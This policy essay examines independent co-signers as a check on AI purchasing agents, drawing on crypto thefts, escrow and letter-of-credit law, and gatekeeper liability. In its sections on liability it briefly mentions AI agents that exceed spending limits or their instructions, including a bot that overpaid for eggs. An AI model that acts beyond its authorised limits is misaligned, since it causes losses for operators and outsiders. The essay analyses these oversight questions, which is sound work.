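Drift, a trading and lending platform, let any two of its five Security Council members make administrative changes with immediate effect. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reports that an attacker used misleading requests to get two members to sign a transfer of control in advance. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* notes that signed transactions on Drift's blockchain normally expire after about 90 seconds. The ones the two members signed used an optional feature that kept them valid indefinitely.

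On 27 March, Drift replaced a council member for unrelated reasons, which cancelled the signatures the attacker had collected. By 30 March the attacker had enough new ones. On 1 April the attacker took control and withdrew about $285 million in roughly 12 minutes.

The KelpDAO case is closer to outside co-signing. KelpDAO ran a bridge, a service for moving tokens between blockchains. The bridge released tokens when a single outside verifier, operated by the company LayerZero, confirmed that a message was genuine. On 18 April 2026 the verifier confirmed a forged message, and the bridge lost about $292 million.

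Unlike Liminal, LayerZero's verifier had a source of facts to check against, but the attackers had corrupted it. By LayerZero's account, they altered two of its internal servers to give false information to the verifier and correct information to the company's monitoring tools. They then flooded an outside data provider with traffic, and the verifier continued with only the two corrupted servers. Schrock's rule against treating an incomplete check as a pass would have suited this situation better.

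At Chainflip, a service for swapping cryptocurrencies, 150 computers called validators each held a share of the signing key. White reports in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that a signature needed 100 of them. An attacker still took about $12.6 million on 21 November 2026. The company says a flaw in a third-party networking library let the attacker run code on validators' machines and extract their key shares, according to Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*.

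| Theft | Approvals required | What the attackers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bitfinex | Two of three | One device, if Ledger Labs is right |
| WazirX | Four of six | Signatures from three deceived employees and a login to Liminal's service |
| Bybit | Three | One developer's computer at the software supplier |
| Drift | Two of five | Two members willing to sign misleading requests |
| KelpDAO | One outside verifier | Control of two servers and the means to disable another data source |
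| Chainflip | 100 of 150 | One flaw in software on the validators' machines |

Chainflip required fifty times as many approvals as Drift, but its validators shared a weakness. Rausand and Lundteigen describe this kind of weakness in engineering as a coupling factor.

### Requests that move no money

The Bybit signers approved an instruction that changed control but transferred no money, so a rule requiring a co-signer for every payment above $25,000 would not have caught it. The decisive step was also a change of control at WazirX and Drift, and a higher limit at Bitfinex. The large payments came afterwards, when no safeguard remained to stop them.

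The same thing happened on 29 October 2026, when attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance in what *Binance Hit by Record-Breaking $6.3bn Hack in Largest Crypto Heist* (Poireault, 2026) calls the largest cryptocurrency theft in history. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains how they emptied one of the biggest wallets. They needed Binance's key to sign a short note giving their program control of the wallet. The note would work only if it carried the wallet's next transaction number, which kept changing because the wallet was always paying customers. The attackers therefore got Binance's systems to sign fifty notes with consecutive numbers, and one matched. A little over three minutes later, a single transaction took about $2.53 billion.

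EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports Binance's preliminary finding that the intruders reached its internal signing service and bypassed the usual withdrawal process. A co-signer would have had good reason to question fifty requests to hand over the same wallet, but one attached to the withdrawal process would not have seen them. For a co-signer to see them, the blockchain itself would have had to require its signature.

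The purchasing agent could similarly ask to raise its own spending limit, add a supplier to the approved list, or change who may approve payments. None of these requests spends money, but each could make later thefts easy, so they should go to the co-signer regardless of value. They are probably rare enough for a person to examine each one carefully.

### The missing successes

These cases show how co-signing fails but not how often. The public would hear about five large losses whether co-signers had stopped 95 of 100 attempted thefts or none of five. A company has little reason to announce a failed theft, and some thieves presumably avoid well-defended wallets.

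Nobody can calculate from the public record what share of wrong transactions a commercial co-signer catches without knowing how many requests it refuses and how many of those turn out to be fraudulent. Co-signing firms could publish these figures. The best-documented refusals here are Liminal's two, which are known only because the theft succeeded. Blockaid's *Cosigner*, a security company's description of its automated co-signer, lists several famous thefts but doesn't give the number of thefts its product has stopped.

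### Reading and simulating the transaction

Signers can respond to blind signing by decoding the transaction on a second device. In *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits counts Bybit's failure to do this among the immediate causes of its loss. But the firm considers the practice unrealistic for most people and says few users, if any, routinely check a transaction by more than one method. It recommends a standard for displaying transactions in readable form.

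Readable displays work best when the wallet can do only a few things. Rivas and colleagues point out that an existing standard lets some wallets show the parts of a message, but not what an instruction nested inside it will do. They suggest Bybit should have used a simpler wallet program that allowed only ordinary transfers. The signer would then have needed to check little more than a recipient and an amount. A company could restrict its purchasing agent in the same way, by having it fill in a payment form instead of sending free-form commands to the bank.

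Another option is to simulate the transaction by running it on a copy of the blockchain to see what would change. A simulation of the Bybit instruction should have shown that it replaced the wallet's program. But Liminal's later reply describes how signers at Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency platform, used a simulator and still lost control of their wallets. Malware on their computers altered the transaction after the simulation, as they signed it. Liminal has an interest in this comparison, since it supports the claim that WazirX's computers were to blame. Even so, the simulation has to use the exact data that the signature covers, and it should run on a computer that malware on the signer's computer can't reach.

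### Delaying the transaction

BlockSec argues that a time lock would have given Drift a chance to block the transfer of control. With a 24-hour lock, the pending change would have been public for a day, and the three council members whom the attacker had not deceived could have raised the alarm.

A delay helps only if someone checks the transaction through a different channel. If Bybit's signers had spent a day rereading Safe's altered website, they would still have seen a routine transfer. Someone must also have the power to cancel the transaction, but a thief who steals that power can block legitimate payments. The delay must also apply to changes to its own length and to the list of approvers, or the thief will change those first.

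A busy wallet can't delay every transaction. The Binance wallet had made 18.9 million outgoing payments, many to customers who expected their money quickly. But Binance could have delayed any note that gave away control of the wallet without delaying withdrawals. Attackers also tend to prepare in public. The WazirX thief set up the malicious programs eight days ahead, and the Binance attackers spent about 37 hours preparing on public blockchains, including rehearsals with small sums. A monitoring service might notice such preparations, but it would recognise them much more easily once it could connect them to a pending transaction.

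### Automated co-signers and the right to refuse

Blockaid says its co-signer examines the raw transaction instead of the website's version, simulates it, and applies the customer's rules and its own threat detection, within milliseconds. If the transaction fails these checks, the service does not sign it. This design addresses what went wrong at Bybit and WazirX, and is the nearest commercial equivalent to the co-signer proposed for agents.

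Blockaid goes too far when it says that malicious transactions could not go through even if thieves had compromised every human signer. The co-signer is itself a small wallet with two keys, either of which can sign for it. Blockaid holds one, and the customer holds the other to override a refusal. Thieves who had compromised all the customer's signers would presumably have the override key too. The override is useful when the service makes a mistake, but it also means that Blockaid cannot veto the customer's transactions. If an agent's operator is not trusted, someone outside the operator's company would have to hold the override key.

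Blockaid also says its product could have protected Drift. That is plausible if Drift had made the co-signer's approval mandatory. If Drift had only added the co-signer as a sixth signer and still required any two signatures, the attacker's two would have been enough.

LayerZero changed its own rules after the KelpDAO theft. At first, its *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) described the loss as a direct consequence of KelpDAO's decision to rely on a single verifier. The security firm OpenZeppelin notes that LayerZero recommended several verifiers, but that using only one was common and appeared in default reference materials. LayerZero later apologised. The Defiant's *LayerZero Admits Mistake in 1/1 DVN Setup Tied to $292M Kelp Hack* quotes its admission that "we didn't police what our DVN [verifier] was securing".

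LayerZero's verifier now refuses to sign for any application that relies on it alone. As far as the accounts of their cases show, BitGo and Liminal applied rules that their customers had set, and they signed when the customer's approvals looked complete. A refusal that the customer could not switch off would have protected both exchanges better than another key, if the co-signer had also checked the request against something the thief did not control. But LayerZero's rule binds only its own verifier. The protocol still lets an application rely on a single verifier, so a customer who finds the rule inconvenient can look for a less demanding one.

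## What escrow agents and letters of credit show about a signer's duties

After the 2024 theft, WazirX and Liminal disagreed about what Liminal had promised by signing. Escrow agents, who hold money for both sides of a deal, and banks that pay for goods under letters of credit do a job similar to Liminal's. Courts have been ruling on these agents' and banks' duties to their customers since at least the 1930s.

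### Escrow in a house sale

Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $800,000 for a house. The buyer doesn't want to pay before owning it, and the seller doesn't want to give up the deed before getting the money. They write instructions for an escrow agent, who collects the buyer's money and the seller's signed deed. The instructions might require a title insurance policy, proof that the seller has paid off an old mortgage, and the money from the buyer's loan, all by 30 June. Once the agent has these, the agent pays the seller and has the new ownership recorded. If anything is still missing after that date, the agent normally returns the money to the buyer.

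An escrow agent has to follow the instructions exactly and stay neutral. *Escrow, closing, and settlement*, a guide from the title insurance company First American, describes neutrality as the agent's primary duty. The instructions belong to both sides, so neither can change them alone. If raising Bitfinex's withdrawal limit had also required a lender's consent, the thief would have had to deceive the lender too.

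Buyer and seller may disagree about whether a condition has been met, for example whether a patched roof counts as a repaired one. The escrow agent has no authority to inspect the roof and decide who is right. It keeps the money while they negotiate, and if they can't settle, it can hand the money to a court and ask it to decide who gets it, a procedure called *interpleader*. A co-signer that receives conflicting instructions from a company and its lender would need a similar procedure. Without one, the co-signer would block the payment by not signing, which favours whichever party wants to stop it.

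### What an escrow agent need not check

*Summit Financial Holdings, Ltd. v. Continental Lawyers Title Co.* (Brown, 2002) sets out the limits of an escrow holder's duties. Furnish had borrowed $425,000 from Talbert, which transferred its right to repayment to Summit. When Furnish refinanced, the escrow company followed its instructions and paid Talbert, although its own title report mentioned the transfer. Summit never got the money from Talbert, and it sued the escrow company and lost. The California Supreme Court held that an escrow holder must comply strictly with its instructions but has "no general duty to police the affairs of its depositors". The escrow company owed Summit no duty because Summit was not a party to the escrow.

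A co-signer with the same duties would protect the company that wrote its instructions, and perhaps a lender that also signed them, but not a stranger whose home address the AI agent was trying to buy. If co-signing is meant to protect outsiders, a law or contract has to give the co-signer a duty to them.

The holder also doesn't have to judge whether the bargain is a good one. In a 1934 case, a California court found that an escrow holder had no duty to tell a buyer that the seller was acquiring the land in the same escrow and reselling it at a substantial profit. *Lee v. Title Insurance and Trust Company* (Gargano, 1968) relied on that case to reach a harsher result. The buyers of a property in Stockton alleged that the escrow company knew other people in the deal were defrauding them and kept quiet. The court assumed this was true and still found no duty to tell them. It reasoned that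 a holder that heard of a fraud would otherwise have to decide whether to believe it. The victim could sue if the holder kept quiet, and everyone could sue if it passed on a false report, so few prudent firms would accept the work.

This argument is a good reason not to make a signer investigate every rumour, but it gives little support for letting the signer stay silent about a fraud it knows of. Brown's opinion cites *Lee* but limits an escrow holder's duties to its instructions only "absent clear evidence of fraud". Another court, in a case summarised by the law firm Riker Danzig, required escrow agents to disclose facts that a reasonable agent would see as evidence of fraud, but not to investigate them. In *Escrows Can Be Negligent, Even While Following Escrow Instructions*, Talkov wants California's courts to go further and make clear that obeying instructions is not always a defence.

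The disclosure rule seems to be the best model for co-signers. It removes most of the dilemma in *Lee*, because the signer reports what it saw and leaves the judgement to someone else. Under this rule, a reviewer who noticed that the pump invoice came from a web address registered last week would have to tell the controller before signing, even if every written condition was met.

### California's rules for escrow companies

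Customers need a reason to trust an escrow company they don't know with $800,000. In California, the Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (DFPI) oversees independent escrow companies under the Escrow Law, while other agencies regulate title insurers and brokers that handle escrow. The DFPI had 700 licensed escrow companies under its supervision at the end of February 2026, according to the minutes of its *Escrow Law Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026).

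The DFPI's *Application for Escrow Agents, Joint Control Agents, and/or Internet Escrow Agents License* (2020) requires a new company to have a tangible net worth of at least $50,000 and liquid assets that exceed its current liabilities by at least $25,000. Someone in the company needs five years of responsible escrow experience, and everyone named in the application must submit fingerprints. Companies that handle property sales must also join the Escrow Agents' Fidelity Corporation, which compensates its members for losses from fraud, theft and embezzlement. Companies that handle only certain other kinds of escrow instead need a bond of at least $125,000 against dishonesty by their staff.

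Every company also posts a small surety bond. Under section 17202 of the California Financial Code, the amount starts at $25,000 and depends on how much the company usually holds for customers. BondExchange's *California Escrow Agent Bond* gives the top amount as $50,000, plus $5,000 for each extra location. A company that usually holds $20 million therefore posts the same bond as one that holds $400,000, and neither bond would cover the money from one house sale.

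Other rules keep customers' money apart from the company's. The company must hold this money in a bank account that allows immediate withdrawal, and ask the bank to alert the DFPI and the Fidelity Corporation if the account closes. Under section 17410, escrow money is never the company's asset, so the company's creditors can't take it. Each year an independent accountant prepares a report with audited accounts. The report is due within 105 days of the end of the company's financial year (*DFPI Monthly Bulletin*, 2025), so a theft on the first day of that year could go unreported for more than 15 months.

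A co-signer that never holds money doesn't need a trust account, but the requirements for capital, experience and audits would suit it. Its auditor would examine the evidence behind a sample of approvals and refusals instead of checking bank balances.

### How escrow fails

The holder sometimes steals the money. The minutes record that the DFPI barred one person for misappropriating more than $500,000 of escrow funds and falsifying records. In *Admin. Action Statewide Escrow Inc. Accusation to Revoke* (2025), the DFPI alleges that 145 unauthorised transfers left a company's trust account $416,552 short, and that the company had not reconciled the account for about a year. According to *Axiom Notice and Summary of Findings* (2026), a whistleblower alerted the DFPI to suspected embezzlement at Axiom, which had one owner and one employee. The DFPI appointed a conservator to take charge of Axiom's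 accounts.

This danger mostly doesn't carry over to co-signing, because a co-signer with one of two required keys can't pay anyone without the other key, while an escrow company can empty its trust account by itself. But Statewide's missing reconciliations are still a warning, since the rule requiring them was of little use until an examiner asked to see them.

Fake escrow firms take deposits and keep them. Escrow Cases, an index of public records, lists an unlicensed firm that failed to return the money from a cancelled house sale. A fraudster could similarly set up a fake co-signing firm and persuade a company to register that firm's key. A public register of licensed co-signers and their keys would make this harder, if the bank checked it.

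Forged instructions are the most relevant failure, because a holder can follow them faithfully and still pay a thief. Escrow Cases lists a 2019 theft in which amended instructions came from a hacked email account. In November 2025, Escrow Technologies told the DFPI that someone had hacked its trust account. Escrow Cases describes a faked call from the bank and a $3.8 million shortage. The DFPI took over the company's trust accounts on 8 December.

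Such attacks seem to be increasing. The American Land Title Association's *ALTA Study Finds Seller Impersonation Fraud Attempts More Than Double* (2026) reports a sharp rise in attempts to sell a property by posing as its owner. At the DFPI meeting, the lawyer Jennifer Felten warned that AI voice imitations are becoming highly convincing. A signer that confirms a new account number by phone should therefore dial a number already in its own records and never rely on an incoming call. Banks may also share the blame for some losses. *$17M in escrow funds gone overnight* (Kallergis, 2026) reports that a Palm Beach law firm is suing its bank after more than $17 million disappeared from its escrow account.

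### Paying against documents

In a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay a seller who presents certain documents. Suppose an American shop orders clothes from a factory in Taiwan. The factory ships them and gives the bank an invoice, a packing list, an insurance certificate and a bill of lading, which is the carrier's receipt for the goods. The bank compares these documents with the terms of the letter and doesn't inspect the clothes. It must pay if the documents match the terms, even if the buyer complains about the clothes, and can refuse if they don't, even when nothing is wrong with the clothes.

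The main exception is fraud. Flint (2019) traces it in American law to *Sztejn*, a New York case from 1941 in which the bank knew of the seller's fraud. The exception is narrow because the buyer or bank needs strong proof of fraud.

A former banker writes on The International Trade Blog about a buyer who learned that the stitching on a shipment of trousers had closed off one of the pockets, and asked the bank not to pay. The banker replied that bad stitching was no reason to refuse. But the bank could refuse if the documents contained a discrepancy, even one unrelated to the stitching, and at least half of all sets of documents did.

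*The Role of Letters of Credit in Payment Transactions* (Mann, 2000) reports data collected in the summer of 1999 on 500 letter-of-credit transactions, 100 at each of five banks in the United States, half for buyers and half for sellers. The sellers' documents matched the letter of credit only 27 percent of the time, so about 365 of the 500 sellers had no right to payment when they asked for it. The buyers waived the discrepancies and paid in full in all but one case.

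The exact mismatch rate is uncertain. Mann relied on the banks' own records, and Gillette (2000) argues in *Letters of Credit as Signals* that banks have reason to report doubtful discrepancies, because the buyer can easily waive them but may be angry if the bank misses one. Bergami cites an International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) estimate of 60 to 70 percent worldwide, which is close to Mann's figure. In an Australian survey published by the ICC, most exporters reported rates of 25 percent or less, though exporters may forget mistakes that did them no harm. Mann's finding about waivers matters more here, and most replies to the study offer explanations for it.

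### Why keep a veto that buyers nearly always waive

A buyer who wants the goods gains little by refusing. Corré (2000) points out in *Reconciling the Old Theory and the New Evidence* that the buyer still owes the money under the sales contract, and that a refusal can damage a valuable relationship. Strict terms therefore matter most when the two sides don't expect to trade again. Most discrepancies are also unrelated to the quality of the goods. Gillette notes that only 4 percent of the discrepancies Mann found were incorrect shipments, and 2 percent were partial shipments. The right to refuse can still be valuable to buyers even if they seldom use it.

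Katz (2000), in *Informality as a Bilateral Assurance Mechanism*, describes the veto as a threat. Buyers and sellers often know things they couldn't prove in court, such as that a factory has been cutting corners. A buyer who suspects this can insist on perfect documents. A seller who has done good work can expect the buyer to waive errors in the documents, and so saves the cost of perfecting them. The threat rewards good work even though buyers hardly ever carry it out. In this account, part of the bank's job is to keep its own customer, the buyer, from using a trivial mistake to avoid paying a fair bill.

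In *Voest-Alpine Trading USA Corp. v. Bank of China*, the market price of a chemical fell before shipment and the buyer asked for a discount. The seller refused and shipped the goods, and a bank then found discrepancies in the seller's documents. A buyer in that position has an obvious reason to become strict about paperwork. A company could likewise use a co-signer's refusal as an excuse to pay its suppliers late.

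Mann argues that the letter reassures the seller about the buyer, since a bank would not lightly vouch for an unreliable customer. The bank typically charges about a quarter of one percent, or $2,500 on a $1 million sale. Katz objects that an ordinary reference from the bank could give the same reassurance for much less, and that reputation alone is an expensive guarantee. Suppose a bank issues 1,000 such letters a year and would lose 5 percent of this business by breaking one $1 million promise. At a discount rate of 10 percent, it would need an extra profit of $2,000 on every letter to make keeping the promise worthwhile. Katz puts the expected cost of enforcing the promise in court at no more than about $1,000 per letter. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a co-signer should accept written legal duties rather than rely only on its reputation.

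Waivers work in trade because the buyer is risking its own money and usually knows more about the deal than the bank does. A co-signed payment should follow the same principle, so only the party a condition protects should be able to waive it, and the agent should never be able to waive any condition. For example, the company's controller could waive a condition that protects the company from its agent, but not one that protects a lender.

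If the co-signer found discrepancies as often as Mann's banks did, the controller would have to consider about 15 waivers a day on the 20 large payments, and would probably start granting them out of habit. Corré suggests that sellers' documents often fail because the clerk who assembles them had no part in negotiating the letter and would have to search for its terms. A software agent should do better because it can read the terms every time. A mismatch would then be unusual enough to deserve attention, but a perfect match would still prove little about honesty, since a thief has more reason than anyone to get the paperwork right.

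### Written conditions or judgement

Escrow agents and banks paying under letters of credit are narrow signers, which check an action only against written conditions. These checks are predictable and take little work, and an auditor can repeat them later and compare the results. A signer that judges an action on its merits must be allowed to refuse, for example, the purchase of a new pump without citing a broken rule, and an auditor can't easily tell whether such a refusal was wise.

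Suppose that two of the purchasing agent's five wrong payments a day are for things nobody wanted, and the other three are double payments or payments to fraudsters. Good conditions could stop most of the double payments and fraud. A signer who judges the merits would then be looking for two wrong payments in 1,000. If each review costs $50, reviews catch half of these payments, and the company can't recover the money, review is worthwhile only for payments above $50,000. That threshold is twice the $25,000 limit and would leave out the pump. It would be higher still if the company could return unwanted goods. Judging the merits is easier to justify for irreversible actions that could do great harm.

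A condition is easy to test only if the signer can look up the answer. California's escrow companies often can't when they pay brokers' commissions after a house sale. DFPI auditors had found escrow payments for the school fees of a broker's child. At the March meeting, an official from the Department of Real Estate presented several possible rules. Escrow companies could pay only the broker; the broker, affiliated agents and companies those agents wholly own; or anyone the broker names. Several escrow professionals on the DFPI's committee favoured paying only the broker. One said that her company already avoids paying agents' companies because checking who owns them is burdensome and often inconclusive.

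For the $40,000 pump payment, a narrow signer might test these conditions:

| Condition | Where the co-signer looks | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before the invoice date, the company signed an order for this pump at no more than $45,000 | The company's signed order | The site doesn't need a pump |
| The invoice is for $40,000 and carries the order number, and the co-signer has not approved it before | The original invoice and the co-signer's own records | The supplier is overcharging |
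| The supplier's bank has confirmed the account number, which has not changed for 30 days | The co-signer's own file on the supplier | An employee secretly owns the supplier |
| An employee who did not place the order signed for a pump with the serial number on the invoice | The signed delivery record | The pump is faulty |
| Neither the company nor the supplier has reported a dispute about the order | A log that both can write to | Nobody has noticed the problem yet |
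| Both the company and its lender signed any change to these conditions at least a day ago | The co-signer's log of changes | A forger deceived both of them |

If the co-signer can't get an answer, the condition fails. When the co-signer refuses, it names the failed condition so the company knows what to correct. The controller may waive the delivery record, for example to pay a deposit, but must record a reason that an auditor can read later. Nobody may waive the check on the account number, because a thief who had fooled the controller would ask for that waiver.

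People inside the company are better placed to notice most of the problems in the last column. The site's engineer knows whether the old pump still works, and could approve the order before the agent places it. Having an outsider judge an order's merits makes more sense when others distrust the company, because its own engineer may then be under pressure to approve.

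## Who pays when a co-signed action does harm

The co-signer approves the $40,000 pump payment without noticing that the supplier's account number has changed, and the money goes to a thief. The thief owes it back but has disappeared, so someone else has to bear the loss. The choice of who bears it also affects later payments, because whoever expects to pay has a reason to prevent the next theft.

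### Operator, developer, co-signer or recipient

The operator is the obvious first candidate to pay. It chose the agent, set its limits, profits from its work, and controls the supplier records that a thief often has to alter. The developer of the underlying model knows more about the agent's weaknesses and can correct one for every customer at once, but it can't see the operator's suppliers or purchase orders. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney thinks AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That makes sense when a model ignores a clear spending limit, but less sense when the instruction was vague or a thief deceived an agent that did exactly what the operator had asked.

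The co-signer had the last chance to stop the payment. Who pays also depends on who received the money. The law generally requires a supplier that receives the same payment twice to return one of them. A thief won't return the money, but the thief's bank could have compared the name on the account with the name on the payment. However, Citi's online user agreement (2026) warns customers that the receiving bank may go by the account number alone, even if the account belongs to someone other than the named payee.

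Wagman writes that no rule currently decides who pays when an agent stays within its budget but misjudges what the user wanted. Wagman wants the industry to settle this in advance, for example by assigning the loss to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Card companies did something similar when they introduced chips. They made whichever party had not adopted the technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which was a strong reason to upgrade.

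Which party can prevent a loss at the lowest cost depends on the error. If a model regularly misreads decimal points, it is the developer. If nobody needed the pump, it is the company, whose engineer could have said so. If an account number was changed, it is probably the co-signer, provided it keeps its own file on the supplier. A contract could divide losses by cause, but the parties would then argue about the cause, as WazirX and Liminal did, so the contract also needs a default payer. The operator seems the best choice, since it decided to use the agent and can negotiate with both the developer and the co-signer beforehand.

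### When the agent itself cannot pay

The law of agency governs people who act on behalf of others. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of someone whose agent may spend up to $100 to send a document overnight. If the agent spends $150 without authority, the agent owes the extra $50. Human agents are careful because they know this, but a software agent can't pay and has nothing to lose.

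It can also be hard to say whether an agent exceeded its authority, because nobody writes complete instructions. Agency law fills the gaps with implied authority to do whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. Even this apparently clear mistake would be harder to judge during an outbreak of bird flu, when an agent would have to weigh high prices against going without a staple food. A co-signer liable for approving unauthorised purchases would face the same uncertainty, which is a good reason to define its liability by written conditions.

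*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) finds that agency law is better at identifying the problems AI agents raise than at solving them. For example, an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website leaves open which methods are acceptable and when the agent should ask for consent. The usual remedies are to give the agent suitable incentives, monitor it, and enforce the rules against it. Kolt argues that these may not work when agents act at unprecedented speed and scale and people can't interpret their decisions, and calls for new legal and technical infrastructure. A co-signer that is liable for its approvals could be part of that infrastructure, because an injured party could sue it.

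Arbel and colleagues would instead give AI agents something to lose. They propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate identifying it, and its AI manager could give subordinate agents limited permission to use that certificate. If the A-corp harmed someone, damages would come out of the money it needs for computing power. Its AIs would therefore avoid harmful acts even if they cared only about their own goals. The human owners could also be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

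This works only if the A-corp has enough money. An owner could run a risky agent through an A-corp with only $10,000, and a victim who lost $40,000 would recover at most a quarter of that from the A-corp. The certificate shows which A-corp acted but not whether it can pay. An outside co-signer could check the A-corp's assets and refuse any action that might do more damage than those assets would cover.

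### Liability for gatekeepers

Making a co-signer pay for harm it failed to stop is a form of *gatekeeper liability*, which holds a third party legally responsible for failing to stop wrongdoing that needed its cooperation. Accountants and underwriters, for example, can be liable when a company whose shares they helped sell turns out to be a fraud.

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) gives four conditions under which this approach is likely to work. Penalties on the wrongdoer must be failing to deter serious misconduct, and gatekeepers must lack sufficient reasons of their own to prevent it. Gatekeepers must also be able to stop it reliably, even if the wrongdoer wants to find a more obliging one. The law must be able to make them detect it at a reasonable cost.

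An agent clearly meets the first condition if its operator is anonymous or bankrupt, but not if its operator is a solvent company that bears its own losses. The third condition is the hardest for co-signing to meet. If the company can choose another co-signer after a refusal, or pay from an account that needs no co-signature, liability will drive business away from careful co-signers without stopping many wrong payments.

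The law could make the co-signer liable for nothing, for losses caused by a careless review, or for losses from every error it misses. We can compare these rules using the earlier example of the automated co-signer that checks all of the purchasing agent's payments. It earns $3 for each approval and nothing for a refusal. The average payment is $2,000, and nobody recovers money that is wrongly paid out.

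Under the strictest rule, the co-signer owes the whole loss *L* whenever it approves a wrong payment. If *F* is its fee and *p* is the probability that the payment is wrong, approving it makes sense only when *F* is greater than *p* × *L*, or

*p* < *F* / *L*.

A co-signer that earns a $3 fee per payment and must cover the full $2,000 when a payment is wrong breaks even at an error rate of 0.15 percent. The actual rate is 0.5 percent, or five payments in 1,000, so a co-signer that cannot review the payments should refuse them all.

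A review that catches 80 percent of wrong payments and refuses 2 percent of proper ones changes this. Of 1,000 payments, the co-signer approves about 976, one of which is wrong. The error rate among approved payments is about 0.10 percent, below the limit. The expected loss on each approval is about $2.05, which leaves $0.95 of the fee to pay for the review. Because the co-signer also reviews payments it refuses and earns nothing from them, this comes to $0.93 per payment reviewed.

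| What the co-signer owes for a missed error | Average earnings per payment if it approves everything unread | Average earnings per payment if it reviews, before the cost of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3.00 | $2.93 |
| The full loss, but only if its review was careless | −$7.00 | $2.93 |
| 30 percent of the loss, however careful it was | $0.00 | $2.33 |
| The full loss, however careful it was | −$7.00 | $0.93 |

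A co-signer with no liability earns the most by approving every payment without reviewing it. Even if reviews were free, it would lose about $72 a day in fees on the payments it refused. Concern for its reputation might still make it careful, but customers rarely learn how many errors a co-signer misses.

Full liability gives the co-signer a strong reason to review, but leaves it only $0.93 to pay for each review. The co-signer also has to pay for errors that a proper review would have missed. It can raise its fee to cover these errors, and has to for large payments. On the $40,000 pump payment, the expected loss after a review is about $41, so a flat $3 fee would be far too low. If a person reviews the payment for $50, with the same accuracy as the software, the fee has to be about $92, or 0.23 percent of the payment, which is close to what banks charge for a letter of credit.

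### Refusals and the cost of excessive caution

A fully liable co-signer will also refuse too much. If a $2,000 payment has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, approving it costs the co-signer $20 on average, so a co-signer that earns $3 will refuse. But if refusing a proper payment costs the company $50 in delays and phone calls, the company would be better off taking the risk. The company benefits from a refusal only when the chance of error exceeds about 2.4 percent, sixteen times the co-signer's limit of 0.15 percent.

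Letting the fee vary with the risk solves much of this problem. The co-signer could offer to approve the doubtful payment for $25, and the company could decide whether avoiding the delay was worth the price. Paying the same fee whether the co-signer approves or refuses would remove the temptation to approve, but it would make the problem worse, because a fully liable co-signer could then earn its fee without any risk by refusing everything.

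Higher fees cause a different problem when the co-signer can't tell careful clients from careless ones. Hamdani (2003) warns in *Gatekeeper Liability* that strict liability can then drive out honest clients. Suppose a law requires co-signatures to protect outsiders, and 90 percent of requests come from careful companies, whose agents are wrong 0.5 percent of the time. The rest come from careless companies, whose agents are wrong 5 percent of the time. If each error does $2,000 of harm, the expected cost after review averages $3.80 a request. Careful companies that gain only $3 from each action will stop using agents for this work. If the careless companies gain more and stay, the average cost rises to $20 a request. A co-signer can avoid this by charging each company according to its record, but new companies have no record.

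Partnoy (2001), in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, suggests making firms that vouch for securities liable for fraud however careful they were, but only for a share of the damages. Firms could set that share by contract, subject to a legal minimum. Courts would then not have to decide whether a firm had been careful enough.

With a 10 percent share, the purchasing agent's co-signer could still make $2 a payment by approving everything unread. With a 30 percent share, it would make nothing that way, while a review costing up to $2.33 would pay for itself. When the fee is $3, 30 percent is the share that justifies spending the most on a review. The right share depends on the fee and the error rate, so a single percentage set by law could be badly wrong for some kinds of action.

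Limiting liability to carelessness leaves even more money for reviews, but someone has to decide what counts as careless. The calculation used to choose which payments to review can also be used to choose which checks to make. Suppose phoning the supplier's bank costs $10 and would catch one wrong payment in 1,000. The call prevents an average loss of $2 on a $2,000 payment and $40 on the pump, so skipping it would be careless only for the pump. But a careless review can look careful on paper, as the nurses' double checks did.

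### What loan co-signers show

Lenders have long used the strictest of these rules. A person who co-signs a loan promises to repay it if the borrower doesn't. In the United States, a federal rule requires many lenders to warn co-signers that they may have to pay the full amount, and that in most states the lender doesn't have to pursue the borrower first.

The effect of co-signers on repayment is hard to measure because lenders tend to ask riskier borrowers for them. Loans with co-signers could therefore have more defaults than other loans even if the co-signers prevented many. *Cosigners as Collateral*, Klonner and Rai's study of savings and loan groups in South India, found that co-signers did improve repayment.

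A loan co-signer is usually a relative or friend who knows the borrower and can pressure them for years. An outside firm that approves 1,000 payments a day has no such relationship with the agent, and social pressure doesn't work on an agent. The firm can pressure the operator, for example by charging more after each loss. The loan evidence therefore supports making someone with influence over the operator liable, but it provides little information about whether liability improves the review of individual payments.

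### American law on bank transfers

If a thief uses a company's login to send a wire transfer, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code usually determines whether the company or its bank bears the loss. Every American state has adopted this article, which covers most business transfers between banks.

A bank normally has to refund a payment that its customer did not authorise. But the bank and the customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a password or a second approval. The customer then bears the loss if the procedure was *commercially reasonable* and the bank accepted the payment in good faith, followed the procedure and followed any written instructions restricting which payments it may accept. Even then, the customer can recover the money by proving that the thief did not get access through the customer's own staff, systems or information.

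A judge decides whether a procedure was commercially reasonable by considering the customer's wishes, the usual size and frequency of its payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. The law also treats a weaker procedure as reasonable if the customer chose it after turning down a reasonable one and agreed in writing to be bound by payments made under it.

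A federal appeals court applied that rule in 2014 in *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank*. Thieves used an employee's stolen login to send $440,000 from the escrow company's account to Cyprus. The bank had offered "dual control", under which a second authorised user must approve each wire. Choice Escrow had declined it twice, and argued that it often had only one authorised person in the office. The court held that dual control would have been reasonable for the company, so the company bore the loss.

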